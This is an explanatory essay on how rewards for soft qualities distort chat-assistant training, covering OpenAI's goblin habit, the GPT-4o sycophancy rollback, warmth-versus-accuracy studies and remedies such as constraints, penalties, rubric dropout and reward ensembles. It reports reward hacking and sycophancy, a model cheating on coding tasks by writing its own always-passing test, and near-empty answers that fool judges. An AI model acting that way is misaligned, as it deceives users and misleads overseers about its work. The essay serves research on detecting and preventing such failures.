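Training a commercial chat assistant is less controlled than an experiment, where researchers can plant a single flaw in a reward and observe the effect on the policy. A company combines many rewards, reuses one model's answers to train the next, and learns about some faults only from its users. OpenAI has described two such faults in ChatGPT, both of which began with a reward for something softer than correctness.

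### Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's odd habit of using creature metaphors to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI trained the model to follow this prompt with a reward for the Nerdy style. The reward turned out to favor creature metaphors, so an answer might score higher for calling a software bug a little goblin.

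After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then looked at where they occurred. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

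To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI hasn't published how much higher the scores were, the number of datasets (16 of 21 and 160 of 210 would both give 76.2%), the reward's wording or its weight. The difference in scores may have been small, since a method like GRPO can turn a slight edge in score into a large advantage, but OpenAI hasn't named its training method.

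The audit shows that the reward had a bias and that the model's habits moved in the same direction, as in the experiments with planted biases. It is less clear that this was reward hacking in the strict sense, because OpenAI published no measure of how good the Nerdy answers were over the same period, and some users presumably liked the mentions of goblins.

### How the habit left its context

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. The company tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions quadrupled from 1% to 4% of answers with the Nerdy prompt, they might have quadrupled from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. The same parameters produce the answers in both conditions, so an update that makes a word more likely after one prompt can make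 it more likely after others.

Reused training data is a second way that such a habit can spread. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If playful answers earn high rewards and some of them mention goblins, the model mentions goblins more often, and some of those answers become training examples. The next model imitates them, so it starts its own reinforcement learning with more goblins in its answers, and a biased reward has more of them to reinforce.

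OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Reused data could explain this, but so could the biased reward, which may still have been in use because GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the creature examples.

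OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

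The case prompted a controlled experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", with the same system prompt before every example, and then tested them under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", a Qwen3 model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. A Llama model mentioned them in 60.1% and 50.5%, respectively.

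The habit stayed more confined to the training prompt when that prompt was more distinctive. With one called Playful Mentor, the rate under the training prompt was 61.9 percentage points above the average under other prompts. The team repeated the experiment with 15 prompts and three further behaviors, training 120 models in all. The more a training prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with having no system prompt, the more the behavior stayed confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3 and 0.59 for Llama.

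This agrees with goblins being concentrated under the Nerdy prompt. But a leak of a fraction of a percent is noticeable in a product with hundreds of millions of users, even though it would hardly register in such an experiment.

Earlier training can also make a habit spread beyond the prompts under which it is later trained. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, and then under more specific prompts, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Much of this drop is expected because the first stage had already made goblins common under all prompts, but the second stage also raised the rate about equally under all of them. OpenAI's loop follows a similar order if general training examples contain the habit before the next round of rewards begins.

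A behavior can also spread without any reuse of data. In another of the team's experiments, a model learned through GRPO to cheat on programming tasks by defining its own test that always passed. It cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. The model learned an exploit rather than a style, and the team didn't run the goblin experiment with reinforcement learning. Still, a developer who rewards cultural tact only on etiquette questions has reason to check the assistant's answers about tax or software too.

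### When approval weakened the main reward

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer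 agreeable answers, so the new signal probably pushed the model towards giving them.

A main reward can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose training uses GRPO and adds a second signal to the main one. By the formula that Ichihara and colleagues derived, the correlation between the main reward and the advantage then changes as follows:

| Added signal | Correlation of main reward with advantage |
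|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Same spread, unrelated to the main reward | 0.71 |
| Twice the spread, unrelated | 0.45 |
| Same spread, correlation of −0.5 with the main reward | 0.50 |

In the last row, the answers that users like tend to score low on the main reward. The numbers only illustrate the mechanism. OpenAI hasn't said what its primary signal measures, how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a score, or what weights it used. It calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no training run without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

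OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of those it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had added thumbs ratings to the reward, so the test was a poor reference score. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of honest advice would probably pass it.

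The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, although sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for. OpenAI released the model anyway because the metrics were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and conceded that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users from every culture. A single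 score for cultural appropriateness has the same limitation.

Research on other models also suggests that approval is a misleading reward. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study in *Science* by Cheng and others, who tested 11 models and ran experiments with 2,405 people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Participants who received validating advice became surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also trusted the validating assistants more and preferred them, so a reward based on their ratings would favor the worse advice.

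*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states formally that training on a learned reward increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. In its goblin audit, OpenAI looked for a similar association between creature words and high scores. One could compare the scores of agreeable and other answers in the same way before training starts.

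Sycophancy has remained common since the rollback. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves validation. The models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Of the failures cited in the grading, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them withhold validation from users who deserved it, and about half of these new failures were severe. A reward that only penalizes agreement could have the same side effect, such as an assistant objecting to a good farewell plan.

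### Training models to sound warm

The two OpenAI accounts describe products in which many things changed at once, whereas Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, deliberately changed only warmth. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The models learned by imitation and received no reward, so the experiment can show that training for warmth reduces accuracy, but not that a model exploited a reward.

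For the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite messages with reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings while preserving all factual details. They spot-checked 50 rewritten messages to confirm that the details were preserved. The examples therefore taught the models a manner of speaking and, as far as the researchers could tell, no false facts.

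The team tested the models on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and requests for disinformation. In some versions of the questions, the user expressed an emotion or suggested a wrong answer. Another copy of GPT-4o marked the free-text answers, and the team compared a sample of its marks with human ones. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were than the original models'.

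| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. The abstract reports that error rates increased by 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on plain questions was smaller. Error rates rose most on medical questions, by 8.6 points, and least on general knowledge, by 4.9.

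Standard tests showed almost none of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested two other explanations for the increase in errors. Warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Fine-tuning itself might have caused the errors, so the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Simply instructing a model to be warm had effects similar to warm fine-tuning, but weaker and less consistent.

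### Was warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the experiment lacked a neutral control, meaning a model fine-tuned on the original conversations with their tone unchanged. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three 8-billion-parameter models on the original answers, on warm rewrites, or on rewrites whose tone depended on the subject.

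Neutral training reduced accuracy about as much as warm training. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell by 7.0 points after training on the original answers and 5.7 points after training on the warm ones. The losses were 7.0 and 6.7 points on general knowledge, and 5.0 and 5.3 points on medical questions. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

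Their results are a good reason not to blame warmth for every loss after warmth training, but they don't overturn the earlier study. Two of these three tests were multiple-choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found the damage in free-text answers. The neutral models also imitated ChatGPT's old answers, while the warm models imitated GPT-4o's rewrites, which may have been better in other ways. The earlier study's cold control avoids that difference because its answers were also rewrites, but cold answers are not neutral, and their directness may have helped accuracy.

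Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments suggests that tone does matter. They assembled 4,803 training questions that resembled the tests and had GPT-4o answer each one twice, once warmly and once in a tone suited to the task, such as direct for mathematics and firm for correcting mistakes. Most scores changed little with either version. The exception was a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally (percent honest):

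| Model | Before training | Warm answers throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 68 | 55 | 62 |

All three models became less honest after warm training and did better with the varied tone. Both versions used the same questions and the same model to write the answers, so a mismatch with the tests can't easily explain the difference. However, the test has only 125 items, and the firm answers trained the models more or less directly to resist pressure.

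### A reward for empathy with a term for accuracy

Shi and colleagues also ran one experiment with an actual composite reward. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters using GRPO on 3,000 messages from people describing emotional situations. A small judge model scored how well each response understood the person, how warmly it was phrased and whether it met the person's needs. With H for the harmonic mean of these three scores, the reward was

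r = H − 0.001 · (tokens beyond 768) + 0.5 · q

where q is the same judge's rating of general quality, including accuracy. The judge had no answer key, so q could reward an answer for seeming accurate.

After 500 training steps, the model's empathy score on counseling questions had risen from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. GPT-4o assigned these scores. It had helped prepare the training messages but did not supply the reward. The model's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35% to 29%, and its honesty score fell from 26% to 20%. These tests used a system prompt with instructions to answer accurately and without emotional language. The reward, given only in emotional conversations, thus appears to have affected the model's answers to plain factual questions.

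Here, too, the average changed little, falling by less than one point across the ten tests other than the one for empathy, because small gains in programming and medical knowledge offset part of the losses. The evidence for the losses is thin, though. The drop in honesty amounts to seven or eight questions, and the general-knowledge test required an exact match, so it could mark a correct answer wrong for its wording. The team trained only one model once and published no reward curve, so it is unclear whether the model exploited its judge or gave up some accuracy for real empathy.

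## Do constraints, penalties and changes to training prevent it?

A reward with a fixed weight on empathy, like the one Shi and colleagues used, keeps rising as answers show more empathy, however much they already show. A developer who wants only enough of a soft quality can instead set a minimum and train for accuracy subject to it. Other remedies keep the reward but penalize known tricks, or change which criteria or reward models count during training.

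### Setting a minimum

Let a be an answer's accuracy, s the judge's score for appropriateness and τ the required minimum. The problem is then

maximize E[a] subject to E[s] ≥ τ

where E is the average over prompts and answers. The usual method turns this into a single score, the Lagrangian:

L = E[a] + λ(E[s] − τ)

The multiplier λ is never negative. It acts as the weight on appropriateness, but the training procedure sets it instead of the developer. After each update of the policy, λ changes too:

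λ ← max(0, λ + η(τ − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average appropriateness of the latest batch and η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises when s̄ is below τ and falls when s̄ is above it. Suppose τ is 0.6, η is 2 and λ starts at 0.

| Step | Batch average s̄ | Change in λ | New λ | Gain from raising an answer's s by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
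| 3 | 0.75 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

After the third step, only accuracy counts, so flattering the judge further earns nothing. If the average later drops below 0.6, λ rises again.

λ can also rise too far. If the batch average stayed at 0.40, λ would grow by 0.4 per step and reach 1.6 after four steps, passing 1.43, the weight above which the wrong but gracious answer about the farewell gift scores higher than the right but blunt one. Unless the developer caps λ, a minimum that the policy can't reach therefore leads to a heavy weight on manners.

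### Two early versions

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to counter the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had charted. They trained GPT-2, an early and small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They scored the replies with an average of other automatic measures of vocabulary and diversity, without human ratings.

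When the team trained on either reward alone, the reference score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the peak a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two peaks found separately, and the team estimated it by fitting a surface to data from several runs. They then trained the model to bring each reward to its proxy point while staying as close as possible to the starting model. In the best variant, the multipliers on the rewards could turn negative, which pushed a reward back down if it overshot.

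This variant scored higher than training with the best fixed weights the team had found in ten runs, and it was more stable when they trained three times as long. But setting the thresholds 10% too low or too high gave worse results, and finding the right ones took ten runs and repeated access to the reference score. Searching for them during a single, longer run saved much of that computation, though in the example the team plotted, the search settled on a local optimum.

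*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the same mathematics to helpfulness and harm. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for each quality and also marked each answer safe or unsafe. One model learned to score helpfulness, and another, the cost model, learned to score harm, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Training maximized the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the average harm score.

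After three rounds, annotators flagged 2.45% of the model's answers as harmful, compared with 53.08% at the start, and people also found it more helpful. The constraint can't explain all of this improvement, because the team also collected new preference data in every round and searched for prompts that still provoked harmful answers. A better test of the constraint is the team's comparison of its adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Very high and very low weights made the model either less helpful or more harmful, and even moderate weights did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

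### Constraints under GRPO

Neither of these methods used GRPO. As shown earlier, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight on appropriateness in any group where all answers are equally accurate. A multiplier is also a weight, so it would cancel in those groups too.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, observed the effect in a small model that answers questions about images. The aim was to limit both harmful help and refusals of harmless requests to 10% of the relevant prompts. If p is the scorer's estimate that an answer to a harmful request gives real help, the answer's reward is

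r = 1 − (1 + λ)p

The factor 1 + λ cancels in every group. During training, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 while the limit remained unmet. The model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of adversarial test prompts, compared with 8.9% after standard GRPO without a limit.

One fix is to leave out the division. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) instead normalize the reward and each constraint separately before applying the multipliers. They also make all the weights, including the main reward's, add up to 1. Raising a multiplier then reliably strengthens its constraint. When they combined the scores first, changing one multiplier also altered the influence of the others through the shared denominator. Separate normalization kept behavior closer to the specified limits in a simulated grid, a driving benchmark and mathematics problems, with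 task performance as good or better. Like GDPO, it still magnifies scores that hardly vary.

### A biased judge moves the minimum

A constraint compares the judge's average with a fixed number, so it needs more from the judge than a correct ranking. Suppose a judge overrates appropriateness by b on average. Training then stops pressing for more when

true average appropriateness = τ − b

If the minimum is 0.6 and the scorer overstates appropriateness by 0.16, λ starts to fall when true appropriateness is only 0.44. Han proves the corresponding result for upper limits. A scorer that overstates the problem makes the limit stricter than intended, possibly impossible to meet, while one that understates it can leave the constraint with no effect.

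A scorer built from an open model overstated refusals by 0.16, so the 10% limit on refusals could not be met. That limit's multiplier kept penalizing refusals even though the model was refusing only about 2% of harmless requests, which worked against the limit on harm. In another test, Han distorted a second scorer's estimates without changing their order. Inflated estimates drove both multipliers to their cap of 10. With deflated estimates, the multiplier on harm returned to zero and 12.2% of answers were harmful, no fewer than without a limit.

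The remedy was to have a judge label a few hundred training answers and to fit a curve that converts the scorer's estimates into actual rates. Han used the corrected values only for the constraint and its penalty, and kept the raw score in the main reward because the correction gives some different answers the same value. With separate normalization, averages over three training runs were as follows (percent of test prompts):

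| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Limits, raw scores | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The second column is based on only 100 harmless requests. The same judge model supplied the labels for the correction and graded the test. However, a correction based on another model's labels worked about as well, and the judge's labels closely matched a person's labels on 200 answers.

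Much of the constraint's benefit comes from finding a good weight. With Han's second scorer, a fixed weight of 2 on harm led to 8.1% harmful answers and the adjustable multiplier to 7.6%, a difference that could be chance. But Han knew to try 2 only because the multiplier had peaked there. A fixed weight of 1.42, where the multiplier later settled, led to 12.0%. With the open scorer, a fixed weight of 2 did clearly worse than the corrected constraint (9.7% against 7.1%).

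The corrected values stayed within 0.03 of the labeled rates for most of the run in which Han checked them. But the runs lasted only 80 steps, whereas the medical policies that exploited a weak judge trained for hundreds of steps. If a policy finds a new way to exploit the judge, b grows during training, and the trick counts as progress towards the minimum. A constraint therefore limits how much a policy can gain by gaming the judge, but the policy can still meet the minimum that way.

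### Averages and the choice of level

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe, but settled for a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter condition. This compromise matters for culture. Suppose 90 of every 100 prompts concern Germany and their answers score 0.7, while the other 10 concern Mexico and their answers score 0.2. The average is 0.65, which meets a minimum of 0.6, so λ falls to zero even though the advice about Mexico is poor.

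*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) addresses this kind of compensation between prompts by penalizing violations on each prompt, so that a surplus on one can't offset a shortfall on another. In the example, the German prompts would contribute nothing to the penalty and the Mexican ones would each contribute a shortfall of 0.4. The average shortfall across all prompts would be 0.04, and the penalty would apply until that shortfall reached zero.

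A developer could also set a separate minimum for each culture. With the 19 cultures in CRISP, a batch of 64 prompts would contain three or four per culture, so each multiplier would be adjusted using a very noisy average. A model could also meet the minimum for a broad label such as "Arabic" while failing for Iraq.

Other successors strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and aims to provide that guarantee with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates an answer. All of these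 methods still depend on the model that scores harm.

Someone also has to choose where to set the limit. Tightening Han's limit on harm from 20% to 10% to 5% reduced harmful answers from 12.0% to 7.6% to 6.5%. Under the loosest limit, the multiplier was back at zero by step 53, and the model ended up no safer than one trained without a limit. An operator may know what rate of harm is tolerable, but few people could say what an appropriateness score of 0.6 means for someone who has just received a farewell gift, and Moskovitz and colleagues' results suggest that a poor guess leads to worse results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated their method with a learned reward model, and again set the threshold by plotting its scores against those of a more trusted model. In a cultural task, that would require ratings from people who know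 the customs.

### Penalizing known tricks

Penalties are simpler. A developer notices a trick and subtracts points for it. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) trains models to answer biomedical questions from retrieved documents, with the reward

R = r · (1 + φ) + P

Here r is the basic reward and φ measures whether the documents support or contradict the answer. φ can double the reward of a correct answer or reduce it to zero, but can't make a wrong answer's reward positive. P is −0.5 if the tag that marks the answer is missing, −0.3 if the answer has fewer than 50 characters, and 0 otherwise. P is outside the product, so φ can't weaken the penalty.

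*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) uses similar penalties for medical multiple-choice questions. One penalty depends on how many words the model writes before the part reserved for reasoning. Such rules take almost no computation to check, but an answer of 51 characters avoids the penalty for short answers even if the extra words are useless. When the model exploits the reward by collecting points for format, *What Broke & Why* instead recommends removing the incentive with a gate like those described earlier.

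Penalties can also replace one form of reward hacking with another. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows this for a penalty on verbatim copying. A 9-billion-parameter model was rewarded for long answers that stayed faithful to retrieved documents. Copying helped it earn this reward, because a document almost always supports a sentence copied from it. When the team added a copy penalty, copying decreased, but 67.4% of the output became vacuous and the model declined 64.5% of the questions. Vacuous sentences, like copied ones, make few claims that a checker could find unsupported. A KL penalty kept copying at the untrained model's level, but answers became shorter and emptier and refusals increased.

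The paper traces part of the problem to GRPO, which gives one advantage to the whole answer. Among the sentences that training either reinforced or discouraged, it reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones, 75.5% of those that paraphrased the documents, and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. Whether a sentence was reinforced therefore depended more on the rest of the answer than on its own quality. The proposed remedy gives each sentence its own advantage. For cultural advice, training could then reward the sentence that recommends opening the gift separately from the friendly closing, if a judge can score individual sentences reliably.

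A penalty for stereotyping could have a similar side effect. If a judge deducts points whenever an answer makes a claim about Germans, the safest answer avoids such claims and tells the employee to observe what colleagues do. The penalty therefore needs to be paired with a reward for useful content. CRISP's scale guards against vague advice by giving it at most 3 out of 5.

### Adding criteria as tricks appear

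A rubric can include criteria against known forms of reward hacking. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, examined answers from early training runs that had earned suspiciously high scores. They wrote criteria against the patterns they found and applied them in later stages, where training became more stable. They also found that training for creativity and empathy weakened strict instruction-following, and that training for instruction-following made answers less creative, so they trained in stages instead of combining all the rubrics at once.

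That conflict is as much a trade-off as a flaw in the rubrics, and better criteria against gaming wouldn't remove it. A developer who rewards both accuracy and cultural tact faces a similar conflict. Training for them in separate stages avoids combining the two rewards into one score, but a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught, so the developer has to test the first skill again after the second stage.

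*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, a method that adds new criteria during training, which is faster than waiting for a run to finish. In a run on clinical counseling, it added a penalty at step 5 for telling clients about insights they hadn't yet had. In creative writing, it added one at step 10 for circular dialogue that only sounds profound. On new prompts, the penalized behaviors were less common after training with Dynalize than after training on the reward model alone.

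Penalizing a behavior should at least make it less common, so a drop in penalized behaviors doesn't by itself show that the answers improved. The method also removes some penalties and later restores some of them, which suggests that a behavior can return once it is no longer penalized. Each new criterion requires more judging, and the judge must recognize the reward hacking. It failed to recognize the invented refusals described earlier, even when its prompt warned against them.

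### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) starts from the observation that a fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. Shan and Shao similarly describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one brittle version of the criteria. The remedy hides a random fraction f of the criteria at each training step and computes the usual weighted score from the rest:

R = Σₖ mₖwₖsₖ / Σₖ mₖwₖ

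Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, sₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as met, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it is hidden. The same criteria count for all answers to a prompt, since comparing answers graded on different criteria would be meaningless. At least three criteria always count. The change takes one line of code and needs no extra calls to the judge.

The table shows the average reference score between steps 400 and 600, when the ordinary runs were already declining.

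| Task and model size | All criteria | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

In science, the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the reference judge rejected also fell for the largest model, from 37.3% to 29.5%. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a lower reference score than hiding none, presumably because too few criteria remained to represent quality.

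Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the largest model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the dropout run's later average. A developer who can regularly check the model with a stronger judge would therefore gain more by stopping training at the peak than by using dropout. Dropout is more useful when such checks are rare or training has to continue for other reasons.

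The smaller gains are also uncertain, because the team trained nearly every version only once. They repeated one, the medical run of the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria hidden. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout, so a difference of three points can arise by chance. The gains in science for the largest model are about twice that size.

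Hiding criteria at random works less well when a rubric states the same requirement several times, as rubrics often do. If three criteria all reward clear organization and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout raises this to 50% by grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding the whole group at once. In the team's comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than hiding criteria individually. The 2.8-point difference comes from a comparison with the weaker of two runs that hid criteria individually, and both Block Dropout runs scored lower than the stronger one.

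The explanation for the gains is still tentative. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout adds noise to the advantage but changes its average only in scale. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which should slow the learning of narrow shortcuts. By the same reasoning, dropout can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. It also probably won't help much against a judge that credits warm answers on every criterion, because the bias affects whichever criteria remain.

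Hiding criteria can also remove an essential one. In the farewell rubric, only one criterion covers the custom itself, which is to open the gift in front of everyone. Hiding half the criteria would remove it at about half the steps, and at those steps an answer that recommends the opposite could earn full marks. The team mentions, but did not test, a version that never hides certain criteria. In a composite reward, the accuracy score and the decisive custom would be obvious choices to keep.

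### Asking several reward models

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several that differ, for example, in their random starting values. If a policy finds an answer that one of them overrates, the others may not share the error. The score can be the members' average or, more cautiously, the lowest score that any of them gives:

r = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Suppose three models score the advice to open the farewell gift in private at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the right advice at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. Both average 0.67, but the cautious rule compares the lowest scores, 0.3 and 0.6, so it ranks the right advice higher.

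*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) tested such cautious rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a larger model in place of the human. In reinforcement learning, the rules always reduced overoptimization and did better than a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty to them prevented overoptimization without lowering performance. But this may not carry over to judges that use rubrics, because in the medical rubric runs described earlier, a KL penalty protected the quality of advice only when it stopped most of the learning.

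This method requires the developer to train several reward models and run all of them on every answer. It fails when the models make the same mistake. If the third model in the example had also scored the private opening at 0.8, that answer would win by 0.8 to 0.6. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Some errors appeared in every member, although ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

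Reward models may well share errors about culture. On CultureForest, the answers that all seven general-purpose reward models picked were worse than random picks, and an ensemble of those models would probably have had much of the same problem. Models trained on data from different communities should make more varied mistakes, but the lowest score may then reflect a real difference between communities rather than an error. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 Germans would open the gift at once and 40 would wait. With one reward model for each group, the cautious rule of using the lowest score would give both definite answers a 1 out of 5, and the noncommittal advice to do what feels comfortable would win with a 4.

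## How can a reward be tested before and during training?

Remedies such as ensembles are easier to choose when the developer knows which bad answers a reward overrates. An ordinary benchmark shows how a reward scores the answers collected for it, but training soon produces different ones. For a prompt x, adversarial evaluation searches for an answer y with a high reward R(x, y) but low true quality Q(x, y) before training produces one. A person or a trained model can do the searching, or the developer can try known tricks from a list, but something other than the reward has to establish that the answer is bad. The edits to medical answers that raised the reward by naming a checklist item were a simple search of this kind.

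### Answers with nothing in them

The simplest attack is an almost empty answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they discovered it when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge rewarded these answers even though it was given the correct result.

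The team then gave ten such answers, including a blank space and a colon, to various judges. The table shows how often (in percent) some of these judges accepted the answers on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average of the ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 9.0 | 15.7 |
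| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.1 |

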